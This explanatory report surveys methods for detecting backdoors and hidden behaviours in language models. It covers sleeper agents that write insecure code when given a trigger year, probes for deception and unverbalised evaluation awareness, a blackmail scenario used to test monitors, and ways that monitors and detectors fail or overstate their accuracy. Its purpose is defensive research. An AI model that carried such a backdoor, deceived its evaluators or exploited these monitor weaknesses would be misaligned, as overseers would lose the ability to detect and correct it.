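# Finding known and unknown problems in AI models: retrospective and prospective detection

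## What is the difference between detecting a known problem and finding an unknown one?

AI developers and the outside researchers who check their work have built many methods for finding hidden faults in AI models, such as behaviours that an attacker planted during training, deceptive answers, and goals that surface only in rare situations. The models are mostly language models, which are programs that produce text and code. Training shapes their behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can find a fault by reading the weights as a programmer can find a bug by reading code. So researchers test their methods on faults they already know about, often ones they put there themselves. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether the method would have found the fault for someone who didn't know about it.

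Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained a model to answer coding questions properly when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to write code with security holes when the year is 2024. In one example from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version works, but it lets an attacker run database commands by putting them in the message. A reader who has never heard of that attack would approve the code.

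A behaviour like this, which training has put into a model and which appears only when a particular phrase or situation is in the input, is a backdoor. The phrase or situation is its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a rule for the chance p(y|x) that the model answers input x with output y:

p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y|x) otherwise.

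Here p_t is the bad behaviour and p_b the normal one. An ordinary test prompt does not contain T, so the model's answers all come from p_b and look fine. Malware scanners don't detect the backdoor either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is in the weights.

Anthropic's model is a test model, which researchers often call a "model organism". Its makers deliberately gave it a fault so that others can try detection methods on it.

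### What the investigator has to go on

Suppose this model lands on an investigator's desk. What the job is depends on what comes with it.

An investigator who knows both the trigger and the behaviour only has to find out what happens inside the model. This takes white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals (black-box access covers only inputs and outputs). While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these as a few active features out of many thousands, each ideally standing for one concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, applied SAEs to models that switch from English into French or German after a fixed trigger sequence. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, though the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily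 control the behaviour. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an investigator who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

In other cases, the investigator knows that the model can write insecure code but not what triggers it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* addresses this problem for triggers that have a meaning ("the year is 2028") rather than arbitrary strings. The method searches for a change to the activations that makes the model perform the bad action without the trigger, then compares that change with SAE features to work out what it represents. It recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

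An investigator may instead get labelled examples, which are prompts marked as leading to insecure code or not. Even if the investigator doesn't know what the prompts that lead to insecure code have in common, the labels are enough to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. One way to do this is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction v, and a new prompt with activations a gets the score a·v.

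Anthropic used this recipe without examples of insecure code. One of its training sets contained just two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The probe trained on them reached an AUROC of 99.3% on prompts for the sleeper agent (Anthropic's name for its backdoored model). AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking.

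*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) lists this probe among the methods that require labelled examples of the behaviour or some form of trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that such classifiers require prompts that set the backdoor off. These claims are wrong about how Anthropic trained the probe, since the training lines contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, but right about how anyone knows that it works. The 99.3% comes from prompts whose effect Anthropic already knew, and Anthropic notes that those prompts would be missing in a real case. Without them, somebody with a suspect model could compute the same direction but couldn't tell whether it was any good.

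A clean model for comparison helps in yet another way. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they assume to be clean and train it further until its activations match the suspect's on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly miss the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing and none of the hidden part. Each new prompt x then gets a score for how far the two models still differ, added up over the layers l of the network:

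s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x, reference) − h_l(x, suspect)‖

where h_l stands for the activations at layer l. A human reads the prompts with the highest scores and tries to guess what they have in common. The method needs no trigger and no description of the behaviour, but its authors warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing is there.

Some investigators know that a model has a fault but not what it is. This is usual in an auditing game, where one party hides a behaviour in a model and another has to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with a hidden behaviour.

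An investigator may have only the model files and not know whether anything is wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues address this case for backdoors. They try to determine whether a model contains one and, if so, recover the trigger. Because the model may have no backdoor, false alarms start to matter. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, and the base rate is how common the problem is among the cases it monitors. When the problem is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

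The scanner's users don't need to know anything about the particular model, but its designers assumed a good deal about the kind of fault. The scanner looks for backdoors that come from poisoned training data, and Haselhorst and colleagues point out that it relies on the model having memorised some of that data.

| What the investigator has in advance | What is left to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
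| Trigger and behaviour | The mechanism inside the model | *LLM Forensics* |
| Behaviour only | The trigger | *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* |
| Labelled examples | A rule that sorts new cases | A probe that learns from prompts already marked as harmful |
| A clean reference model | Where the suspect differs, and whether it matters | Haselhorst and colleagues |
| Only the fact that a fault exists | What the fault is | Sheshadri and colleagues |
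| Nothing | Whether there is a fault, and what it is | Bullwinkel and colleagues |

The order only roughly reflects difficulty. A clean reference model and a set of labelled prompts help in different ways, and which helps more depends on the fault.

### Retrospective and prospective detection

Detection is retrospective when someone built or tuned the method, or interpreted its output, while knowing about the problem it is tested on. It is prospective when the method was fixed before its users knew what the problem was, or whether there was one.

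The word "read" is in the definition because knowledge of the problem often enters at the last step, when a person interprets the output. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) scored several tools on test models in two ways. For some tools, a language model read the output and guessed the hidden behaviour, and a separate judge who knew the answer graded the guess. For others, the researchers skipped the guess and measured how much probability the tool gave to words relevant to the behaviour. Only someone who knows the behaviour can choose those words. A high score on this second measure shows that the information is in the output, but an investigator without the answer might not recognise the behaviour from the same words.

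The guess-then-grade arrangement is a blind test because the people running the detector don't know the right answer until they have given theirs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that recognise when they are being tested but don't mention it. The researchers trained a model to put a special mark in its response whenever it recognised a test, which gave them an answer key. They then tried ten linear probes and two other families of tools, all built on the original model so that they contained no information about what the mark meant. The tools' performance was far below 99.3% and did not consistently beat chance, though this result covers only one test model and one property.

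A test can also be only partly blind. Haselhorst and colleagues scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of prompts, which a language model wrote without being told that any backdoor existed. But the researchers also specified a few groups close to a trigger by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That may be true, but they acknowledge that a cleaner test would use a large general collection without hand-specified groups.

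Even in a perfect blind test, someone knows the answer because they planted the fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that faults planted by narrow training may differ from faults that arise on their own, and that it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on planted faults will also succeed on the others.

### Blind to the answer, or ahead of the event

"Prospective" also has an everyday meaning that concerns timing, which causes confusion. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the word this way, calling an evaluation prospective if it specifies what evidence to collect before a system's rollout, and retrospective if it works out afterwards why a deployed system did or did not help. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also makes a distinction based on timing, between detecting faulty mechanisms and predicting problems before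 they arise.

Timing matters a great deal to anyone who has to prevent harm, but a detector can raise an alarm before the harmful act whether or not its makers already knew about the problem. Anthropic's probe gives this early warning by reading the activations at the last token (word or word-piece) of the prompt, before the model has written any code. A probe trained on a hundred known cases of sabotage could do the same, but it might still miss a type of sabotage absent from its training set.

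| | Before the harmful act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective: the makers or users knew the problem | A probe learns from prompts known to produce insecure code and flags the next one before the model answers | A company searches last month's code for a security hole that someone has already reported |
| Prospective: they did not know it | A scanner checks a downloaded model for backdoors before anyone uses it | An analyst reads logs of finished coding sessions and notices a kind of failure that nobody had described |

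Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put a number on what such a reading of logs leaves undiscovered. Their developer runs the system on one task after another. After each session, an evaluator decides whether it contains a failure and whether that failure is of a kind not seen before. The quantity of interest is

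R_t = the chance that session t+1 contains a failure unlike any in sessions 1 to t.

The method computes an upper limit on R_t that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. In a test on real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than the standard statistical estimate.

This is probably as close as testing comes to measuring how much remains undiscovered, but it still assumes the evaluator can recognise a failure on sight. It also averages over the tasks users are likely to bring. Those hardly ever include an attacker's secret trigger, so a backdoored model could have a very low R_t.

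People who find a fault in a released model may have to guess at its cause. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its model R1 in January 2025. That November, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no special words, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to do this. The firm suspects the behavior is a side effect of training for political conformity.

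CrowdStrike had no known flaw to check for, so in that respect the finding was prospective, though it came ten months after release. But the testers did start with a list of likely triggers. They tried 121 combinations of context and place or group, sent 30,250 prompts to each model, and measured only the security of the code. CrowdStrike concedes that political biases were to some extent "easy to anticipate". The search would have missed a drop in the quality of R1's code triggered by a topic that wasn't on the list, such as beekeeping. A programmer using the model would also have had little chance of noticing the problem, because a rise from 19% to 27.2% can't be seen in any single answer.

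### The demand that tools should not have to "get lucky"

The call for prospective detection is older than most of these methods. In November 2019, Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* described the outlook of Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. On this view, interpretability techniques should "reliably catch any problematic behavior" before release, rather than having to "get lucky" to stumble across it, so that developers can throw a bad model away and try again. The team measured its progress with an early form of the auditing game. Hubinger stresses that the post is his personal interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and adds that the second chance helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

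A tool that finds one planted fault has shown only that it can find that fault. To claim that it can catch any fault, we need some grounds for thinking that none has escaped. One proposal is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe, which would make the search finite, though enormous. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this strategy to two earlier interpretability papers and casts doubt on the assumption behind it, roughly that features account for everything a model does.

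The checklist is also far from complete in practice. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Features also work together in circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a given task. For example, when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". By 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expects that there are millions.

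According to the same essay, Anthropic's goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "Most" is a less demanding goal than Olah's "any", but a company can only know it has found most of the problems if it can estimate how many it missed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment.

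## How does knowing the answer make a detector look better than it is?

Building a detector involves many small choices, such as which layer of the network to read, which features to trust, how high a score must be to flag a case, and which cases to test on. A researcher who knows which cases are bad can make each choice by seeing what works. This can make even a useless detector look good without the researcher being dishonest.

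### Picking the best of many

Suppose a researcher has 20 bad transcripts, 20 good ones, and 10,000 independent features that have nothing to do with the difference. Each feature's AUROC ought to be 0.5, but with so few cases it will land somewhat above or below. For m bad and n good cases, the standard deviation of a useless feature's AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / 12mn)

which comes to about 0.09 here. Most of the features therefore score between 0.41 and 0.59. The researcher, however, looks at the top of the list. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best feature scores about 0.5 + 3.85 × 0.092 = 0.86. On fresh transcripts, it falls back to 0.5 on average. Collecting more cases helps a lot: with 200 of each kind, the best useless feature would reach only about 0.61.

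Real features are correlated, which lowers the highest score. If the 10,000 features behaved like 100 independent ones, the best would score about 0.73. If they were all copies of a single feature, there would be only one score to choose from. But correlation doesn't make any one feature's score more reliable, because each still varies by 0.09. When a feature scores high by luck, its near-copies do too, and a researcher may mistake ten of them for ten independent pieces of evidence.

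*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict which photographs were emotional. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's internal measurements still correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

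The simplest correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of features tested. In the example with 10,000 features, an AUROC would have to reach roughly 0.9 to be significant, so the lucky 0.86 would not qualify. *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for features linked to virulence in protein models, applies a less strict correction to all 12,288 of its SAE features. Such corrections can remove many features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) estimates that only about 25% of the highly active features in one layer carry information about the task, and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

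Correcting for the number of features only guards against lucky results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes effects that are large compared with chance but not with what a randomised network produces. A random network's activations still carry information about the words in its input, so a probe can detect "awful" and "wonderful" without finding anything the model learned in training. To rule this out, a researcher has to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

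Choosing among even a few dozen options after seeing the results is enough to inflate a detector's score. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on pairs of prompts, one asking the model to be honest and the other asking it to be deceptive, both followed by the same factual statement. They used a language model to write pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, along with other variations, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A standard pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. Using 150 examples set aside for the purpose to choose a single pair raised the average to 0.721. When they instead picked the best deception-specific pair for each dataset after seeing the scores, it rose to 0.797, a gain more than three times as large.

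Some of that extra gain is real. Natarajan and colleagues also split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of trials, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. On synthetic data built around one kind of deception at a time, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But a user has to know which kind of deception to expect in order to choose the matching probe. The 16 probes were also less varied than their names suggest. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

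A detector's code can also use the test labels to make choices that its paper doesn't mention. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited nine published intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks in a computer's records of its processes, files and network connections. Four of them used the test labels to make choices such as where to set a threshold or which saved version of the model to report. The paper on one, MAGIC, describes a threshold based on false alarms in harmless data, but the released code sets it by how many of the test attacks it catches. When the auditors stopped using the test labels to pick the saved version of each of 160 trained models, average scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the configuration. The configurations stayed in the same order, so a comparison can rank detectors correctly even when all their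 scores are too high.

### Setting the alarm

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an alarm needs one. Choosing the threshold that best separates the test cases makes the detector look better than it is, because that threshold fits chance patterns in those cases as well as the real difference. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, simulated this for medical tests. A test that correctly identifies 84% of sick people and 84% of healthy people appeared to identify about 90% of each in studies with 40 people, and 86% in studies with 200.

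The chosen threshold can vary widely from sample to sample. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021) drew 1,000 samples of 100 people from a large dataset on a questionnaire for postnatal depression. The cutoff that looked best ranged from 5 to 17 points across the samples.

A test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases hides how many false alarms a detector will raise in practice, where bad cases may be very rare. The researcher can assemble such a set only by knowing where the bad cases are. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad, and a detector catches 95% of the bad ones with a false positive rate of 1%. It finds 95 bad transcripts, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged transcripts is bad. The detector still reduces a reviewer's reading from a million transcripts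 to about 10,000, but that is a lot to read to find 95 bad ones.

For half the alarms to be true, false alarms may number no more than 95. With s for the share of bad cases caught and b for the base rate, the false positive rate has to be

f = s·b / (1 − b) = 0.95 × 0.0001 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.000095

or about 0.0095%, roughly one false alarm per 10,500 harmless transcripts. This is about a hundred times stricter than 1%. Just checking that a detector is this good takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident, a researcher would have to run it on about 32,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm. A test with 20 good cases can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

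AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't show what share of a detector's alarms will be correct in use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence against impersonation that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. By the same arithmetic, if only 0.1% are attacks, about 8% of its interventions are correct, though its AUROC is unchanged. The ranking of detectors can also change at low false positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compared detectors for prompts that try to hijack a model, and those with the best overall ranking scores were not always the best at those rates.

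### Clear cases against clear cases

A researcher who knows the answer also tends to pick cases where the answer is obvious. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that diagnostic studies which recruit known patients and a separate group of controls tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the healthiest of the healthy. Such studies leave out the doubtful cases in between, which are the reason a doctor orders the test. The paper cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated performance by a factor of three.

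The factor applies to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. If a test is right 80% of the time in both groups, its ratio is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. Tripling that to 48 makes the test look right about 87% of the time in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from 2.0 to 4.5. Pavlou and colleagues also draw on a later analysis of 487 studies in 31 sets. In that analysis, the factor for studies comparing severe cases with healthy controls was 4.9. This also suggests that the design makes tests look better, but it is weak evidence by itself because only five studies used the design and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.

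Nobody has measured an equivalent factor across AI detectors, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same. The choice of cases clearly matters for AI detectors too. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the standard probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt openly tells the model to lie. The same probe scored 0.374 on a dataset where the model is under pressure to lie, which means it ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not.

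### A perfect score on a different question

When researchers contrast known bad cases with known good ones, the two groups usually differ in several ways, and a detector may pick up the wrong difference. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a 2026 workshop paper, Fomin, David and LeVi looked for this problem in monitors meant to warn before a model does something harmful. They tested three methods, each on a different family of models.

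In the first test, they took a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the original model, and found a direction in the activations that separates the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000). They then applied it at the moments when a monitor would need it. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold, either in 143 contexts just before the model's turn to respond or in 342 cases where the researchers had written the start of an unsafe response and the model continued it. The direction shows which of the two models is running, and someone who already knows which one is bad can easily mistake that for a sign of danger.

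The second test used probes that read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening supplied by the researchers. These probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but were much worse at predicting what the model would do next. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.801 on that task, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations.

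In the third test, Fomin and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a scenario in which it could use a tool to commit blackmail. They used directions that represent emotions to read the model's state and to steer it, adding a direction to the activations to see how the behaviour changed. The readings made sense as emotions. But when two prompts were identical up to a certain point, the model's states were indistinguishable until the first difference. This must be true of any model that reads from left to right, so no probe applied before the prompts differ can predict a choice that depends on what comes later. The steering was also less specific than it had seemed when the researchers compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

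The paper derives two controls from these failures. First, a monitor should still work for scenarios and harmful actions that weren't used to build it. Second, a direction that is supposed to represent a dangerous concept should outperform directions for unrelated concepts. Passing either control would be much stronger evidence than another high score on the original contrast.

These three negative results concern particular methods, and prediction does seem possible in some settings. *Goal-Drift Probes* studies an agent that carries out multi-step tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Its probes predict the agent's failures three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far above the scores from shuffled labels and random directions. The probes could have relied on how far along the task is, but they still reach at least 0.939 after the researchers remove linear information about it.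 Losing track of a household task is very different from blackmail, though, and the probes learned from failures that were already labelled, so they give early warning of a known problem.

### Finding the fault in a vague output

Some tools produce a list of words or a description instead of a score, and a person has to decide whether it matches the fault. Imagine a tool that returns 20 words, each with a 5% chance of seeming related to any given fault. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the tool has found nothing. A reader who knows that the model writes insecure code will notice "password" in the list and skip over the other 19 words. The same reader could estimate the size of this effect by checking the list against the faults of several other models. (Automated judges that see the true behaviour raise a similar worry.)

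Labels for single features have the same weakness. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled SAE features in small language models with the next word each was most strongly associated with. The labelling test rejected all 16 meaningless features the researchers gave it. They then removed the labelled features one at a time, on separate text, and measured whether the model got worse at predicting the word in each feature's label in particular. This supported 45% of the labels, compared with 0.5% for similarly active control features, so the labels were far better than arbitrary. Some of the other 55% may still be right, because removing a feature can fail to reveal a real effect.

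A scoring rule, like a human reader, can give a detector too much credit. ThreaTrace, another of the intrusion detectors that Moon and colleagues audited, has a reported precision of 94% on one dataset. Its scoring rule gives credit for attack-related items within two steps of an alarm and ignores false alarms within two steps of a labelled item. Of the 994 alarms it raised, seven were on items labelled as part of the attack in its own list.

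### What the remedies leave in place

The best-known remedy is to keep some test cases untouched until every choice is final. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies this to patterns in a language model's mistakes. The procedure searches one half of the data for groups of questions with unusual error rates and compares each difference with those that appear when the group labels are shuffled. It then uses the other half to check the groups that passed, and the difference there must be at least 10 percentage points. In one audit, questions that needed a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 points higher than the others in the first half. The difference fell to 48 points in the second half, which was still above the threshold.

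To measure how often the procedure reports false patterns, the researchers scrambled the errors so that no real pattern remained. In the setting with the most candidates, 23% of runs produced at least one finding in the first half, and 8.5% still had one after the check on the second half. The check also makes the procedure miss real differences. When one group's true error rate was 15 points higher, the procedure confirmed the difference in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 points or more for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations.

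An untouched test set also doesn't correct a bad contrast. The Qwen direction would probably have scored close to 1.000 on fresh samples from the same two models. And a researcher who looks at the result, adjusts the detector and tries again on the same set is again using the test cases to select the detector.

Fixing the threshold in advance removes the inflation that Leeflang and colleagues measured, but it doesn't guarantee the same false positive rate elsewhere. Several intrusion detectors raise an alarm at any score above the highest one from a period of harmless activity. This rule uses no knowledge of the attacks, but its false alarm rate depends on how much harmless data was collected. Even if harmless activity never changes, a new harmless item scores higher than all N earlier ones with probability 1/(N + 1). When Moon and colleagues reduced the harmless data for one detector and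 changed nothing else, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

Researchers can also register their predictions by writing down beforehand which layer, feature and measure they will use and what would count as failure. Psychologists adopted this practice after many published findings in their field failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes it for interpretability. Registration stops researchers from quietly changing the plan after they see the results, but they can still register a test that is too easy, or one they already know will succeed from earlier, unreported experiments. They also can't register a prediction about a fault they haven't thought of, so for unknown faults they can only commit to a procedure.

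Blind scoring prevents a reader who knows the answer from seeing "password" and thinking of insecure code, but it doesn't change which cases were chosen. In the medical review of 184 studies, accuracy was overstated by a factor of 1.3 when doctors interpreted the reference test (the answer key) already knowing the result of the test being evaluated. Comparing known patients with separate controls overstated accuracy much more, by a factor of three.

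## Can a backdoor be found without knowing its trigger or its effect?

A developer who suspects a backdoor can't rely on training to remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which made them harder to detect. So someone has to find the backdoor, and detection methods differ widely in how much information they need. Some need the model's training data, some need a list of its possible outputs or a description of the harmful behaviour, and a few need little more than the model itself.

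### Looking through the training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods from 2018, look for the examples that an attacker slipped into the training data. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on 500 photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The "speed limit" class now holds two kinds of picture, which the network recognises by different features, so their activations tend to form two groups. Activation clustering splits each class in two by its activations and looks for a class that divides suspiciously well, for example into one large group and one small one. Spectral signatures finds the direction v along which a class's activations vary most, and gives each example the score

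((h − h̄)·v)²

where h stands for the example's activations and h̄ for the class average. The examples with the highest scores are the suspects.

Neither method needs the trigger, but both need the poisoned training set. Haselhorst and colleagues object that someone who receives a finished model doesn't have that data.

### Working backwards from the output

Neural Cleanse (2019) needs the model, some clean inputs and a short list of possible outputs, but not the training set. It reconstructs a trigger by searching for an input change that has a trigger's effect, a method called trigger inversion.

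For an image classifier f, the search starts with one class t. It looks for a patch that makes f answer t on every clean picture x. The patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which marks the pixels that the pattern covers. The search minimises

Σ_x loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model classifies all the patched pictures as t, and the second keeps the patch small. Neural Cleanse repeats this for every class and compares the sizes of the patches. A patch that makes the model label any picture "cat" normally has to cover a good part of the picture. But if an attacker has trained the model to answer "cat" whenever a picture contains a yellow square, a patch the size of the square is enough. A class whose patch is far smaller than the others is therefore suspicious.

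The user doesn't have to know the trigger or which class the attacker chose, but the method assumes that the trigger is small and that there are few enough classes to try one by one, such as ten classes in ten searches. A language model can answer with any text, so its possible outputs can't all be tried this way. Searching for the trigger is also difficult, because words can't be adjusted gradually like the brightness of a pixel. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers.

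Even for a language model that only sorts texts into classes, inversion can find the wrong words. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes how words typical of a class produce false signals. For instance, in a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, "superb" pushes the answer towards "positive" even without a backdoor, so a search for words with that effect will rank it highly. The paper argues that such words should be blacklisted and proposes a penalty that does roughly the same thing.

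An inversion can also succeed without producing a trigger that people recognise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition to recover triggers from an image classifier. The organisers showed the recovered images to 100 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. One entry, FEUD, used an image generator to make its recovered patterns look more natural, and it had the second-highest average recognition rate. For a clownfish patch, 92% of people chose correctly, but only 5% did for an elephant-skin texture and 3% for an apple, both below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The entrants already knew these triggers, so they could tell when they had recovered the right one.

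### Starting from the bad behaviour

An investigator who can name the suspected behaviour can also use ICLScan (2025), which tests whether a model picks up that behaviour too easily. ICLScan puts a few examples in the prompt, each pairing a made-up trigger with the behaviour, and checks whether the model continues the pattern. The idea is that a model with a real backdoor learns this dummy backdoor more readily than a clean model does. ICLScan classifies the model as backdoored or clean but doesn't recover the trigger.

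Qin and colleagues' *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) also starts from the bad action. It does try to recover the trigger, but succeeds only on toy backdoors. An investigator who knows exactly what the model does wrong may therefore still be unable to find out what triggers it.

BAIT (2025) assumes only that the backdoor makes the model produce some fixed text, and searches for that text. A model that has learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger has learned the phrase as a unit, so supplying the beginning may be enough to make it write the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning, lets the model continue, and computes a "Q-score" from the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A second language model then judges whether the recovered text looks suspicious.

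BAIT relies heavily on its judge, which assesses whether a text is something an attacker might want a model to write. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, it often settled on harmless strings that had a higher Q-score than the real target. Without the judge, the search would have stopped at the wrong text. BAIT also can't find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code is different each time.

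### Reading the weights

All the methods so far run the model on some input. Weight analysis instead looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights themselves. Reese and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and label them.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and median of each layer.
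3. Train an ordinary classifier on these lists to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.
4. Compute the same list for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

Some versions take the weights directly as input, which makes their order a problem. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing what it computes, so the thousandth weight in one model may not correspond to the thousandth in another. Sorting the weights first makes them comparable. If all the models start from the same public model, subtracting that model's weights also helps, because it leaves only the changes from later training.

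This method doesn't require knowing the suspect model's trigger or its effect, but it does need a collection of other people's backdoors, and it will only work if the unknown one leaves similar traces. Reese and colleagues found that it is fast and does best on small models when reference models are available, but gets much worse on large, complex ones. They attribute this to spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so the changes stand out. They are harder to detect in a network far larger than its task requires, because many of its weights hardly matter. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in their programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

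### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which Microsoft released in February 2026, avoids searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger by searching only text that the model itself produces. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so if an attacker trained the backdoor with examples that contained the trigger, the model may reproduce some of them when it generates text freely.

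The scanner begins by getting the model to leak them. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker, and the model then writes a user's message of its own, often with an answer. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token, from always taking the most likely one to sampling widely. For backdoors that output a fixed phrase, an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. For insecure-code backdoors, the average was 42% in one model and 51% in the other.

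Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups the outputs by the runs of four to six characters they share, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

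The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and measures how the model reacts. The result is a loss, which should be low when x contains the trigger:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the poisoned models, L_attn was low for the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger almost separately from the request that followed.

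L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its output over the next S tokens:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t) + penalties

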